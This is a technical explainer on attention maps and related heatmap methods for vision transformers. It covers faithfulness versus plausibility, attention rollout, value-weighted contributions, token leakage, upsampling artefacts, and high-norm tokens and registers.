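# Attention maps and other ways to explain vision models

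## Vision models, heatmaps and what an explanation should do

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input and returns something about it, such as the name of the object in a photograph or the probability that a scan contains a tumour. The network computes its answer with millions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a particular answer directly off those numbers. Researchers have therefore built tools that try to show the reason. Many of these tools produce a heatmap, a picture that marks some image regions as more important than others, usually in colour on top of the input. An attention map is a heatmap that shows where a model's internal attention falls while it processes an image. It exists only for models that compute attention, and people often take it for the reason behind the model's answer.

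### How a vision transformer works

Most attention maps come from vision transformers. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a network design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. A text transformer works on a sequence of words or word pieces, so the vision transformer cuts the image into square patches to form a similar sequence. An image of height H and width W, cut into patches of side P, gives N = HW/P² patches. Usually the image is 224 by 224 pixels and each patch is 16 by 16, which gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in all.

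Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels in three colour channels, which makes 768 numbers. The model multiplies these by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, the patch token. (In the "Base" size of the model this vector also has 768 entries; in the "Large" size it has 1,024.) The tokens don't record where their patches were in the image, so the model adds a learned position vector to each one. At the start of training the position vectors hold no information about the patches' two-dimensional arrangement, and the model has to learn from data that the fifteenth patch lies directly below the first. The model also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token corresponds to no part of the image and brings the total to 197.

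The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the Base model. In each layer, an attention step gives every token a weighted sum of information from all the tokens, including itself. The weights depend on how well the tokens match by a learned measure. Each layer runs several of these steps in parallel, called attention heads. With 12 heads in each of 12 layers, one image produces 144 tables of attention weights, each with 197 rows and 197 columns. After the attention step, a small network processes each token on its own. After the last layer, a classifier computes a score for every possible class from the class token's vector alone, so the patches affect the scores only through the information the class token has received from them.

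Convolutional networks, the older standard design, slide small filters across the image, so each early feature depends on a small neighbourhood, and the features stay on a two-dimensional grid from layer to layer. A vision transformer has very little of this structure built in, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads attend to most of the image even in the lowest layers.

A model represents its inputs as vectors in an internal space called its latent space. In the Base model this space has 768 dimensions, and every token is a point in it. Two patches from opposite corners of a photograph, or from different photographs, can lie close together in this space if the model has learned to represent them similarly. A heatmap shows positions in the image but not in the latent space.

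### Two meanings of "attention map"

In the strict sense, an attention map is a picture of a transformer's attention weights over the image. The most common method takes the row of weights that the class token uses to gather information in the last layer. It drops the class token's weight on itself, arranges the remaining 196 weights, one per patch, in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Gosthipaty and Paul (2022) do this in a few lines of code in *Investigating Vision Transformer representations*, a tutorial for the Keras programming library, and draw one map per head. The smooth contours in such pictures come from the enlargement.

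Many writers use the term far more loosely. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) classifies heatmaps produced by nearly any method as "attention-based" explanations, including those from Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal features by their effect on the score of one class. In *Attention IoU* (2025), which studies biases in a collection of celebrity photographs, the "attention maps" are Grad-CAM output from a convolutional layer and contain no attention weights. In eye-tracking research, an attention map is a picture of where people looked, as *Vision toolkit part 3. Scanpaths and derived representations for gaze behavior characterization* explains.

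The distinction matters because different kinds of heatmap can differ on the same model. *Specialized curricula for training vision language models in retinal image analysis* describes an example with RetinaVLM, a model that writes reports about eye scans. Its developers wanted to show which parts of a scan mattered for a phrase such as "large subretinal fluid". Attention maps seemed the most direct way, but the maps from the language model inside the system turned out not to be meaningful, so the developers used Grad-CAM instead. Someone who calls both kinds of heatmap attention maps would wrongly conclude that attention maps had worked.

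Even an exact method name can leave unclear how a heatmap was made. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, searched more than 550 papers and found 175 that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Most of the 175 do not fully explain how they adapted the method, which was designed for convolutional networks. Wall and colleagues list six places within a single transformer layer from which researchers could take the features, and the choice changes what the resulting heatmap means mathematically. To understand what a heatmap shows, a reader first needs to know which numbers went into it, and the term "attention map", in its strict sense, at least specifies those.

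### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between the plausibility and the faithfulness of an explanation. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies just as well to images. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. For a heatmap, this means how well the marked regions match what a person expects to see. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. "Reasoning process" is hard to pin down, so in practice researchers who test heatmaps use a narrower criterion, which is how well the map reflects what the model's output depends on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) gives a strict version of this standard, in which an explanation should identify every region that substantially influences the output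 and no others.

A heatmap for a breast MRI classifier can be plausible without being faithful to the model, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the model labels a scan malignant and the heatmap marks the lesion. A radiologist would find that plausible, but if altering the lesion in the image hardly changes the malignancy score, the map is not faithful. Now suppose that most malignant scans in the training data came from one machine that leaves a faint mark in the corner of every image, and the model has learned to rely on that mark. A heatmap that highlights the corner is faithful, but it looks absurd to the radiologist.

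The mark in the corner is a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but has no meaningful connection to the task. A model that relies on one can score well on test images from the same source and fail at a hospital with different equipment. An implausible heatmap that highlights the mark is useful because it exposes this fault, which a plausible map of the same model would hide.

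The breast MRI results support part of this. Most of the class-specific methods that Poolpol and colleagues tried marked the lesion in malignant cases, so a doctor might accept their maps equally. But the methods scored quite differently on faithfulness, which the researchers tested by removing the marked regions and measuring the effect on the model's confidence.

Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need one. They also argue that an explanation can improve people's work without being faithful. They imagine a system for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because the sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but none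 of the highlights would reflect what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg consider perfect faithfulness unattainable, since every explanation simplifies, and would instead ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

A heatmap method can do well on both plausibility and faithfulness. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, scored seven heatmap methods on photographs of Mexican buildings. For plausibility they compared the maps with records of where human viewers had looked, and for faithfulness they removed or restored parts of the image and watched the output. Their own class-specific method had the best average on all four gaze measures and all five faithfulness measures. The ranking of the other methods depended partly on which property was measured. Attention rollout combines the attention matrices of all layers into one map, and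 AttnLRP passes the output score backwards through the network. Rollout did better than AttnLRP on three of the four gaze measures but worse on three of the five faithfulness measures. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between images, so they are weak evidence of a real reversal, but they are still a reason to measure plausibility and faithfulness separately.

### Why attention maps became popular

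People use attention maps partly because they take little extra computation. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) points out that a map needs no additional forward passes (runs of the model on an input), since a transformer computes its attention weights anyway. A method that removes each patch in turn and measures the effect would need 196 more runs for the standard image. The paper still advises readers to treat attention maps as qualitative pictures and not as faithful measurements of the model's behaviour.

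Attention maps also seem credible because the weights are part of the model's own computation, so no second model has to approximate it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported, with a handful of example images, that their model attends to regions relevant for classification. Gosthipaty and Paul put the popular interpretation more strongly and write that the weights determine which part of the image is important. The weights do show how much the tokens contribute at one stage of the computation, but whether a large weight there makes a large difference to the final answer needs to be tested. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that calling any method inherently interpretable is a claim that needs to be checked.

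The main reason attention maps became popular is probably how good some of them look. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, a method that trains a vision transformer without labels. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same photograph, and training adjusts the student so that its output matches the teacher's. The teacher is a slowly moving average of earlier versions of the student. No part of this procedure identifies objects, yet the class token's attention in the last layer often traced their outlines.

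Caron and colleagues also measured the effect by keeping the patches that together held 60% of the attention and comparing their shape with the true outline of the objects, using the best head of each model. The score is the area the two shapes share as a percentage of the total area they cover, so 100 is a perfect match. A small transformer with 16-pixel patches scored 45.9 after DINO training and 27.3 after ordinary training with labels, against 22.0 for a random baseline.

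These numbers are good evidence that DINO's attention tends to fall on objects, but much weaker evidence that an attention map explains a decision. DINO's class token has no label attached to it, so there was no classification for the map to explain. A model also evidently does not need object-shaped attention in its last layer to recognise objects. The transformer trained with labels classified the ImageNet photographs slightly better than DINO (79.8% correct, against 77.0% for a simple classifier using DINO's features), although its maps barely beat the random baseline.

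Later work has weakened the case that the outlines are a general property of vision transformers. *Teaching Matters* (2022) found that three other self-supervised methods, MoCo, MAE and BEiT, can match DINO's overlap with objects. The late layers of label-trained models and of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, did much worse, but their early and middle layers came closer. Someone who inspects only the last layer could wrongly conclude that such a model never separates an object from its background. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) reports that DINO-type models also spread information about objects through the whole network, and that comparing patches recovers some information that the final class-token map misses.

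Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, found that DINO's successors, DINOv2 and DINOv3, are far worse than the original at picking out objects, even though they do better on detailed image tasks once researchers train an extra component on top. The test grouped patches by the similarity of their internal vectors, so it does not directly measure class-token attention maps. Lin and colleagues attribute the poor results to smooth patterns that the vectors form across the image even when the input is pure white noise. On real photographs, these built-in patterns swamped the differences between objects. Scaling the patterns down, with no further training, raised the share of images in which the method located an object from 42.5% to 68.1% for one version of DINOv3, so the model already contained information about objects that the method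 had missed.

### Three questions to keep apart

A single heatmap can seem to answer three questions at once: which parts of an image the model attends to, what it represents there, and what its output depends on. This accounts for a large part of the heatmap's appeal and causes most of the problems with using it as an explanation.

An attention map shows where a model "looks", meaning where the attention weights are large in the layer and head the map comes from. It doesn't show what the model represents at those places, which depends on the vectors there. Two models could have identical attention maps that highlight a lesion, while one encodes the lesion's shape and the other little more than its brightness. The map also doesn't show which changes to the image would change the output. The model that relies on the scanner's mark may also attend to the lesion, and may even represent it in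 detail, without the lesion having much effect on the diagnosis. Finding out how much either one affects the diagnosis requires changing the lesion or the mark and running the model again.

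## How attention maps are computed and what they leave out

Every attention map starts from a table of weights inside one attention head. To fill the table, the head multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) compares the query to a question, the key to a measure of a token's relevance to that question, and the value to the information the token passes on in response. Each of these vectors has 64 entries in the Base model, because the 12 heads split the 768 dimensions equally.

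The head takes the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. If the rows of Q are the queries and the rows of K are the keys, the table of weights is

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

where d is the number of entries in a key, so √d is 8 in the Base model. The division keeps the scores small enough that the softmax doesn't put nearly all the weight on one token. The softmax works on one row at a time. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

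The head's output for token i is then the sum of α_ij v_j over all tokens j, where α_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j and v_j is the value of token j. Another learned matrix turns this output back into a vector of 768 entries. The layer adds the results from all 12 heads to the token from before the attention step, which is called a residual connection. Finally, the small network in each layer (the MLP, for multilayer perceptron) processes the token, and a second residual connection adds the MLP's output to the token.

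An attention map shows the weights α and nothing else from this chain.

### From a row of weights to a picture

*Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the class token's attention row in the last layer as the most direct way to estimate each token's relevance. The choice makes some sense, because the other 196 rows in that layer don't affect the classifier's scores. But the class token has already gathered information in 11 earlier layers, and its row in the last layer doesn't show any of it.

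Each head has its own class-token row, and people usually average these rows to get a single map. Suppose one head puts 0.9 of its weight on a bird's beak and 0.1 on the sky, and another does the reverse. The average is 0.5 for each region, which describes neither head. Averaging also counts every head equally, because each head's weights sum to 1 even if its output is so small that it hardly changes the token. *GMAR* (2025) weights the heads by gradients instead.

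The software then turns the numbers into colours. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) rescale every heatmap so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This puts different methods on one scale but hides how large the original differences were. If the class token gives every patch a weight between 0.0040 and 0.0042, the rescaled map has the same range of colours as one in which a single patch gets half of the attention.

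### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to take the earlier layers into account. They start from the residual connection. If V is the matrix of tokens and A the attention matrix, they approximate a layer as V + AV, which equals (A + I)V, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere). Halving A + I makes each row sum to 1 again. Multiplying these matrices through the layers gives

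R_L = ½(A_L + I)R_(L−1), with R_0 = I

where A_L is the attention matrix of layer L, averaged over its heads. The class token's row of the final R is the map.

A small example has two layers and three tokens: the class token and two patches, p1 and p2. In layer 1, the class token's weights on the three tokens are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), p1's are (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and p2's are (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). In layer 2, the class token's weights are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). A last-layer attention map would therefore rank p2 above p1, with 0.6 against 0.2.

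For rollout, adding the identity matrix to layer 1 and halving gives the rows (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.25, 0.7). The class row of layer 2 becomes (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Multiplying gives

- p1: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.345
- p2: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.275

and the remaining 0.38 belongs to the class token's own starting vector. Now p1 ranks first. More than half of its total (0.18) is information that the class token had already collected in layer 1 and kept. Another 0.075 reaches the class token by way of p2, whose token had taken a quarter of its content from p1.

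This calculation assumes that an attention weight is the share of information that moves from one token to another, and that these shares combine by simple multiplication. It also assumes that in every layer exactly half of a token comes from the attention step and half from the residual connection. The true proportion depends on the lengths of the two vectors, and it can differ between tokens and layers. Changing it in the example changes the result a lot:

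| Method | p1 | p2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| Rollout with no residual share | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| Standard rollout, residual share of 50% | 0.345 | 0.275 |
| Rollout with a residual share of 90% | 0.078 | 0.075 |

With a residual share of 90%, the two patches are almost level. This matters for real models, since *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found that residual connections carry representations strongly from layer to layer in vision transformers. (Some versions of the formula, including the one in *GMAR*, leave out the ½. That doubles the numbers at every layer but does not affect the ranking.)

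Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text, not images. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, then replaced the input words one at a time to see which ones mattered. The effect of replacing each word had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the final layer's raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. On a larger model trained to recognise sentiment, they compared both methods with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They advise caution because of rollout's simplifying assumptions, and *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention would spread information, not of how the model's internal vectors change.

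Rollout is also not class-specific. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout estimates what contributes to the class token, regardless of which class has the highest score. A photograph of a dog and a cat therefore gets the same rollout map whether the user wants to explain the "dog" score or the "cat" score.

Many newer vision transformers have no class-token attention. Nishankar and colleagues compared heatmap methods on seven vision transformers and one convolutional network, and could compute rollout only for ViT-B/16, the Base model with 16-pixel patches. The other six transformers were versions of Swin, PVT-v2, MaxViT, MobileViT and EfficientViT, none of which has a class token. Several also compute attention differently. Swin restricts it to small windows of the image, PVT-v2 first shrinks the grid of keys and values,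 and EfficientViT replaces the softmax with a linear formula that takes less compute. It would still be possible to plot the weights one Swin patch gives to others in its window, but they would show only one of many local interactions, with no special role in the classification.

### What the weights leave out about the values

Last-layer maps and rollout both leave out the value vectors. Suppose the class token gives a weight of 0.6 to a patch whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.3 to a patch whose value vector has length 2. The first patch adds a vector of length 0.06 to the output and the second adds one of length 0.6. An attention map makes the first patch look twice as important, although the second contributes ten times as much.

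Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a correction. They write the output of a head for token i as the sum of α_ij f(x_j), where x_j is the incoming token and

f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O

The matrix W^V and the vector b^V turn the token into its value, and W^O is the output matrix. The method measures the length of the whole contribution, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖, instead of the weight α_ij. This requires no extra training or further runs of the model, since the model already computes everything in the formula.

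Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, a language model, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The length of the transformed vector f(x) typically varied by about 22% around the average for a head, but in the most variable head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The attention weights were most clearly misleading for the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. Many heads give this token a very large weight, but its transformed vector tends to be short when the weight is large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributes little. This is probably because a head's weights have to sum to 1 even when no word is useful to it, so the head puts the surplus on a token that adds almost nothing. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so short vectors did not systematically cancel large weights, though the weights could still mislead in individual cases.

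Similarly, according to *Bifocal* (2026), class-token attention in the image encoder of a vision-language model tends to favour patch tokens with long vectors, whatever those patches contain.

Length alone is not enough either, because vectors can cancel out. Suppose the remaining weight of 0.1 in the earlier example goes to a third patch, whose value has length 6 and points in the opposite direction to the second patch's value. The second and third contributions both have length 0.6, so they cancel. The head's output is only the first patch's contribution, which has length 0.06 and which the norm-based measure ranks last.

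*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) therefore includes direction. Its measure multiplies each token's attention weight by the length of its transformed value divided by the length of the layer's output, and then by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A token whose transformed value points against the output gets a negative score, and the scores sum to 1. In the three-patch example, if the first value is at right angles to the other two, the scores are 1, 0 and 0. These scores correctly describe the sum but don't predict the effect of removing a patch. If only the second patch were removed, nothing would cancel the third patch's contribution, and the output would be about ten times as long.

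The extra information seems to help in practice. Cunningham and Cirone removed tokens from four language models in order of importance. Raw attention weights were worst at identifying which tokens mattered, weights multiplied by value length were better, and the measure that includes direction was best. The main test excluded separator tokens because removing them damages a model for other reasons.

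The evidence for vision models is more limited but supports the same conclusion. *Token Transformation Matters* (2024) argues that methods for explaining vision transformers rely on attention weights and neglect how tokens change in length and direction. It reports that a method that includes these changes did better at matching object outlines and in tests that remove parts of the image. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) uses Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, summed over heads, to visualize what a vision model attends to.

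### What happens to a token between the layers

The MLP works on each token separately, so it cannot move information between patches, but it can change what the attention step has brought in. In the rollout example, 0.18 of the total for p1 was information that the class token picked up in layer 1. If the MLP in layer 1 had cancelled the part of the vector that held this information, rollout would still count the full 0.18. The MLP also mixes the outputs of the heads, which makes it hard to follow one head's contribution through several layers.

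In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) note that attention is only a small part of a transformer block, and they tested methods from text research that take more of the block into account. In their original form, these methods did not do well on vision transformers, mostly because of how they combined the layers. One method multiplied its layer scores, as rollout does, and produced maps for a Base model that were almost entirely zero and performed worse than random. This can't happen with plain rollout, whose rows always sum to 1. Another method gave noisy maps when it started from the first layers. Adding up maps that start from each layer in the second half of the network worked much better, so the early layers may hurt this kind of map more than they help.

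Another problem is that each attention step mixes information from other tokens into each patch token. After several layers, the token at the position of a bird's wing also contains information about the bird's head. If the class token gives that token a large weight, the attention map highlights the wing, even though the information the class token took from it may have come from elsewhere in the image.

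In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured this mixing inside objects. They divided photographs of birds into parts, averaged the final patch tokens within each part, and trained simple classifiers to predict attributes such as wing colour or beak shape from these averages. With DINOv3, tokens from the wrong part predicted an attribute almost as well as tokens from the right part. Natural correlations could also explain this, because a bird's wing colour is often a good clue to its head colour. So they ran the model again with all attention between the parts blocked, which prevents the parts from exchanging information but leaves the correlations in place.

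The advantage of the right part over the wrong one then grew from 0.019 to 0.070 in mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. For portraits of celebrities, where smiling is a poor predictor of wearing a hat, it grew from 0.036 to 0.266. Aniraj and colleagues put the increase at about threefold for birds and tenfold for faces, but it varied widely between models. For MAE, a model trained to fill in missing patches, the score for birds rose only from 0.033 to 0.040.

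The effect was smaller in chest X-rays. In a model trained on these scans, the region that best predicted a finding overlapped the area marked by radiologists in 53% of cases. Blocking the exchange of information between regions raised this to 62%. The exchange therefore explains some of the misplaced evidence, but even without it, the most predictive region missed the marked area entirely in more than a third of cases.

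In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how much classifiers depend on this leakage. They studied models that explain a decision by crediting evidence to particular parts of an image, such as the beak or the tail, and stopped each part's tokens from exchanging information with the rest of the image. On a test with 200 bird species, the accuracy of five such models fell by 33 to 82 percentage points, with one dropping from 82.5% to 0.7%.

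The collapse overstates the leakage, since these models had never seen isolated parts in training. Retraining their last layers on isolated parts is a fairer test, and it suggests that only some models can learn to manage without the leaked information. PDiscoFormer, which discovers object parts on its own, recovered from 55.9% to 85.1%, close to its original 88.8%. ProtoPNet, which compares image regions with learned examples, seems to depend heavily on that information, since it recovered only to 54.3%, compared with 82.9% originally.

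Tomczyk and colleagues also measured leakage by altering the pixels. When they removed all the other parts of a bird, the evidence that these models credited to a part changed by 8% to 52%, depending on the model and on what replaced the pixels. When they removed the part itself, 62% to 108% of its evidence remained, with figures above 100% because removal sometimes increased the evidence. ProtoViT's evidence changed by only about 10% when the other parts were removed, yet more than 80% of it remained when the part itself was removed. The model can probably get the same evidence from either the part or the rest of the bird, so losing one makes little difference.

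Their own classifier gives the cleanest comparison, because they tested it on the same parts with and without isolation. After they replaced a part's pixels with the average colour, 86% of the evidence for that part remained with full attention, compared with 6% with isolation. This difference is good evidence that attention between the parts causes the leakage. Isolation lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points in their tests on birds, aircraft and cars.

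None of these experiments tested an ordinary attention map directly, but the map depends on the same assumption that a token represents the position it occupies. This assumption is partly right, since *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* found that models with a class token preserve spatial information well even in late layers. But a late token can keep a lot of information about its own patch and still carry information about the rest of the object, and the attention weight doesn't show which of the two reached the class token.

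### Enlarging the grid

The last step stretches the grid of weights to the size of the image. In a 14 by 14 grid, each weight covers a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. The stretching is usually done by bilinear interpolation, which places each weight at the centre of its patch and blends the values between centres. If one patch has a value of 1 and its neighbour has a value of 0, the map shows 0.5 at their shared edge and still shows 0.25 four pixels inside the neighbour. The neighbour therefore gets some colour even though its weight is 0. If a tiny lesion lies in the corner of a patch, the brightest point on the map is at the patch's centre, about 11 pixels away from the lesion.

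The errors grow with the size of the patches. Convolutional networks and many of the newer transformers end with a grid of only 7 by 7, where each value covers 1,024 pixels. *On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) shows examples in which enlarging such a grid to 224 by 224 pixels creates importance where there was none or loses importance that was there. In one, images containing a square, a triangle and a circle all end up with essentially the same heatmap. This can happen because a small shape may fit within one or two cells, and no enlargement method can recover an outline that the grid doesn't contain. The paper gives no figures for how often it happens. *CAMERAS* (2021) argues mathematically that bilinear interpolation tends to be more accurate when the grid is closer in size to the image.

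The choice of enlargement method can affect a heatmap's test scores. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) replaced bilinear interpolation with a smoother method and measured the average drop, a score based on hiding parts of the image, where lower is better. Grad-CAM improved from 47.9% to 43.6%, but the closely related Grad-CAM++ got worse, from 45.6% to 47.8%. The paper's own method improved from 79.2% to 39.9%. These methods produce class-specific maps from convolutional networks, but attention maps go through the same kind of enlargement.

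Refining the features before computing the map can give more detail. *FeatUp* (2024) does this for class-specific maps with a trained component that enlarges a 14 by 14 grid of features to 224 by 224, and reports more precise maps. A simpler option is to leave the squares visible. Mehri and colleagues did this when they compared their maps with object outlines, giving every pixel the value of its patch. The result looks cruder but doesn't suggest detail that the model's grid lacks.

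## High-norm tokens that distort attention maps

The brightest spot on an attention map of a bird in flight can be a patch of empty sky. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found such spots in DINOv2, in the label-trained model DeiT-III and in OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. They did not find them in the original DINO, whose clean maps helped make attention maps popular.

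One bright spot can also make the rest of the map hard to see. If a sky patch gets a weight of 0.30 and each of a bird's 40 patches gets 0.01, rescaling the weights to run from 0 to 1 leaves the bird at about 3% of full brightness. The model then appears to ignore the bird, even though the bird gets more total attention (0.40) than the sky patch.

### Where the bright spots come from

Darcet and colleagues traced the spots to tokens with an unusually large norm, which is the length of the token's vector. They mainly studied DINOv2-G, which has 40 layers and about 1.1 billion parameters. At the output, most of its patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These high-norm tokens began to stand out around layer 15 and appeared only after a third of the training. Of six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them.

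The high-norm tokens tended to lie on patches that closely resembled their four neighbours when they entered the model. A patch of sky surrounded by more sky, for example, adds almost nothing to what its neighbours already show, so the model could overwrite its token and lose little information.

Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on individual tokens to find out what information they contained. A model that predicted the position of a token's patch in the image was right for 41.7% of ordinary tokens and 22.8% of high-norm tokens. Its average error was 0.79 grid steps for ordinary tokens and 5.09 for high-norm tokens. Another model reconstructed the patch's pixels, with an error of 18.38 for ordinary tokens and 25.23 for high-norm tokens. The high-norm tokens had therefore lost much of their local information.

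The high-norm tokens had gained information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues picked one token at random from each image and trained a classifier to predict the image's class from that token alone. On photographs of aircraft, the classifier identified the type correctly 17.1% of the time from an ordinary token and 79.1% from a high-norm token, not far below the 87.3% from the class token. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet (65.8% against 69.0%), perhaps because ordinary tokens already pick up enough information from other patches to tell broad categories apart.

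Darcet and colleagues conclude that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. The three tests fit this account, but they only show what an outside classifier can extract, not that the model needs the stored information.

### Registers

If the model needs storage space, one remedy is to add registers, which are extra input tokens that carry no image content. Like the class token, each register starts as a learned vector and takes part in attention in every layer, but the model discards it at the output. Four registers increase computation by less than 2%, but the model has to be trained with them from the start.

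In the models that Darcet and colleagues trained with registers, no patch token had an unusually high norm, and the bright spots disappeared from the attention maps. The registers had the high norms instead, and they held the information that high-norm patches store in models without registers. In a DINOv2 model with one register, a classifier could name the aircraft type from the register 71.1% of the time, close to the 73.3% it had reached from high-norm patches in a model without registers. Its accuracy from ordinary patches was about 15% in both models.

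The cleaner patches helped with some tasks. LOST, a method that finds objects by comparing patches, located an object correctly in 35.3% of images from one standard collection with plain DINOv2 and in 55.4% with registers, though the original DINO still did better, at 61.9%. With registers, DeiT-III improved from 11.7% to 27.1%, but OpenCLIP fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. For OpenCLIP, LOST compared the value vectors, which showed no spots even without registers. The spots were visible only in the queries and keys, which determine the attention weights, so a patch in this model can attract a lot of attention without having an unusual value vector.

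### Moving the activity to an untrained token

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get a similar effect without retraining. In the Base version of OpenCLIP, the high norms appear right after the MLP in layer 6. Fewer than 10 neurons (single units) in that MLP had consistently high activity on the high-norm patches, and they were active on all such patches in an image.

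Their method finds these "register neurons" by averaging each neuron's activity at the high-norm positions over many images and keeping the neurons with the highest averages. It then adds one all-zero token to the input. While the model runs, the method copies each register neuron's highest activity to the new token and sets the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm then forms on the new token, which is not part of the image.

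This experiment also provides the causal evidence that the earlier tests lacked. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero without moving their activity, OpenCLIP's accuracy at matching ImageNet photographs to class names dropped by about 20%. When they moved the activity to the extra token, accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The model's accuracy evidently depends on having a high-norm token, but that token doesn't have to represent a patch of the image.

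Jiang and colleagues could also move the high norms onto chosen patches, which they used to protect CLIP from misleading text. Writing the name of a different object over the pictured one made CLIP choose the written name in 50.5% of cases. Moving the high norms onto the text reduced this to 7.5%, almost the same as painting over the text with its average colour (7.6%). This is strong evidence that a patch's own content stops mattering once its token becomes high-norm.

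The untrained token gave DINOv2 most of the benefit of trained registers. It raised the LOST score from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% for a model trained with registers.

### The 2026 reassessment

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the original tests and extended them to more models. They confirmed the main account for DINOv2-G. Its high-norm patches were about 2.5 times more likely than ordinary ones to lie in low-information areas, again judged by how closely a patch resembled its neighbours.

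Model size is a poor predictor of whether a model has high-norm tokens. OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-S both have them despite having well under 300 million parameters, and OpenCLIP-B has at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. The small and Base versions of DINOv2 have none. These results contradict the general claim that only large models are affected. Darcet and colleagues found that only the largest sizes of DINOv2 have high-norm tokens, but they had already noticed outliers in Base versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III.

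The table gives the results of the three token tests, with the score for ordinary tokens before the slash and the score for high-norm tokens after it. The models divide the image into different grids, so the position scores are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Position correct (%) | Pixel error | Image class correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5 / 7.6 | 337 / 926 | 50.0 / 68.3 |
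| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8 / 8.2 | 573 / 984 | 59.2 / 69.5 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5 / 7.1 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2 / 79.0 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1 / 19.2 | 383 / 522 | 55.6 / 57.0 |
| Swin-S | 19.4 / 13.4 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1 / 76.2 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8 / 100.0 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3 / 63.5 |

Baxevanakis and colleagues counted the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as high-norm. They did this even for DINOv2-S, whose norms form a single group with no real outliers. As expected, its high-norm and ordinary tokens do about equally well at classification. In OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, the high-norm tokens clearly contain more information about the image's class and less about the patch's pixels than ordinary tokens do. The evidence that they lose position information is weak for these two models, because even their ordinary tokens contain little of it.

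The account fails for Swin and PVT, which process the image in stages at decreasing resolution. In PVT-b2, the high-norm tokens are worse for classification, but their positions can be predicted from them perfectly. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute the perfect score to PVT's convolutions, which preserve spatial information. It could also be partly because the high-norm tokens always appear in the same few places, which would make their positions easy to guess.

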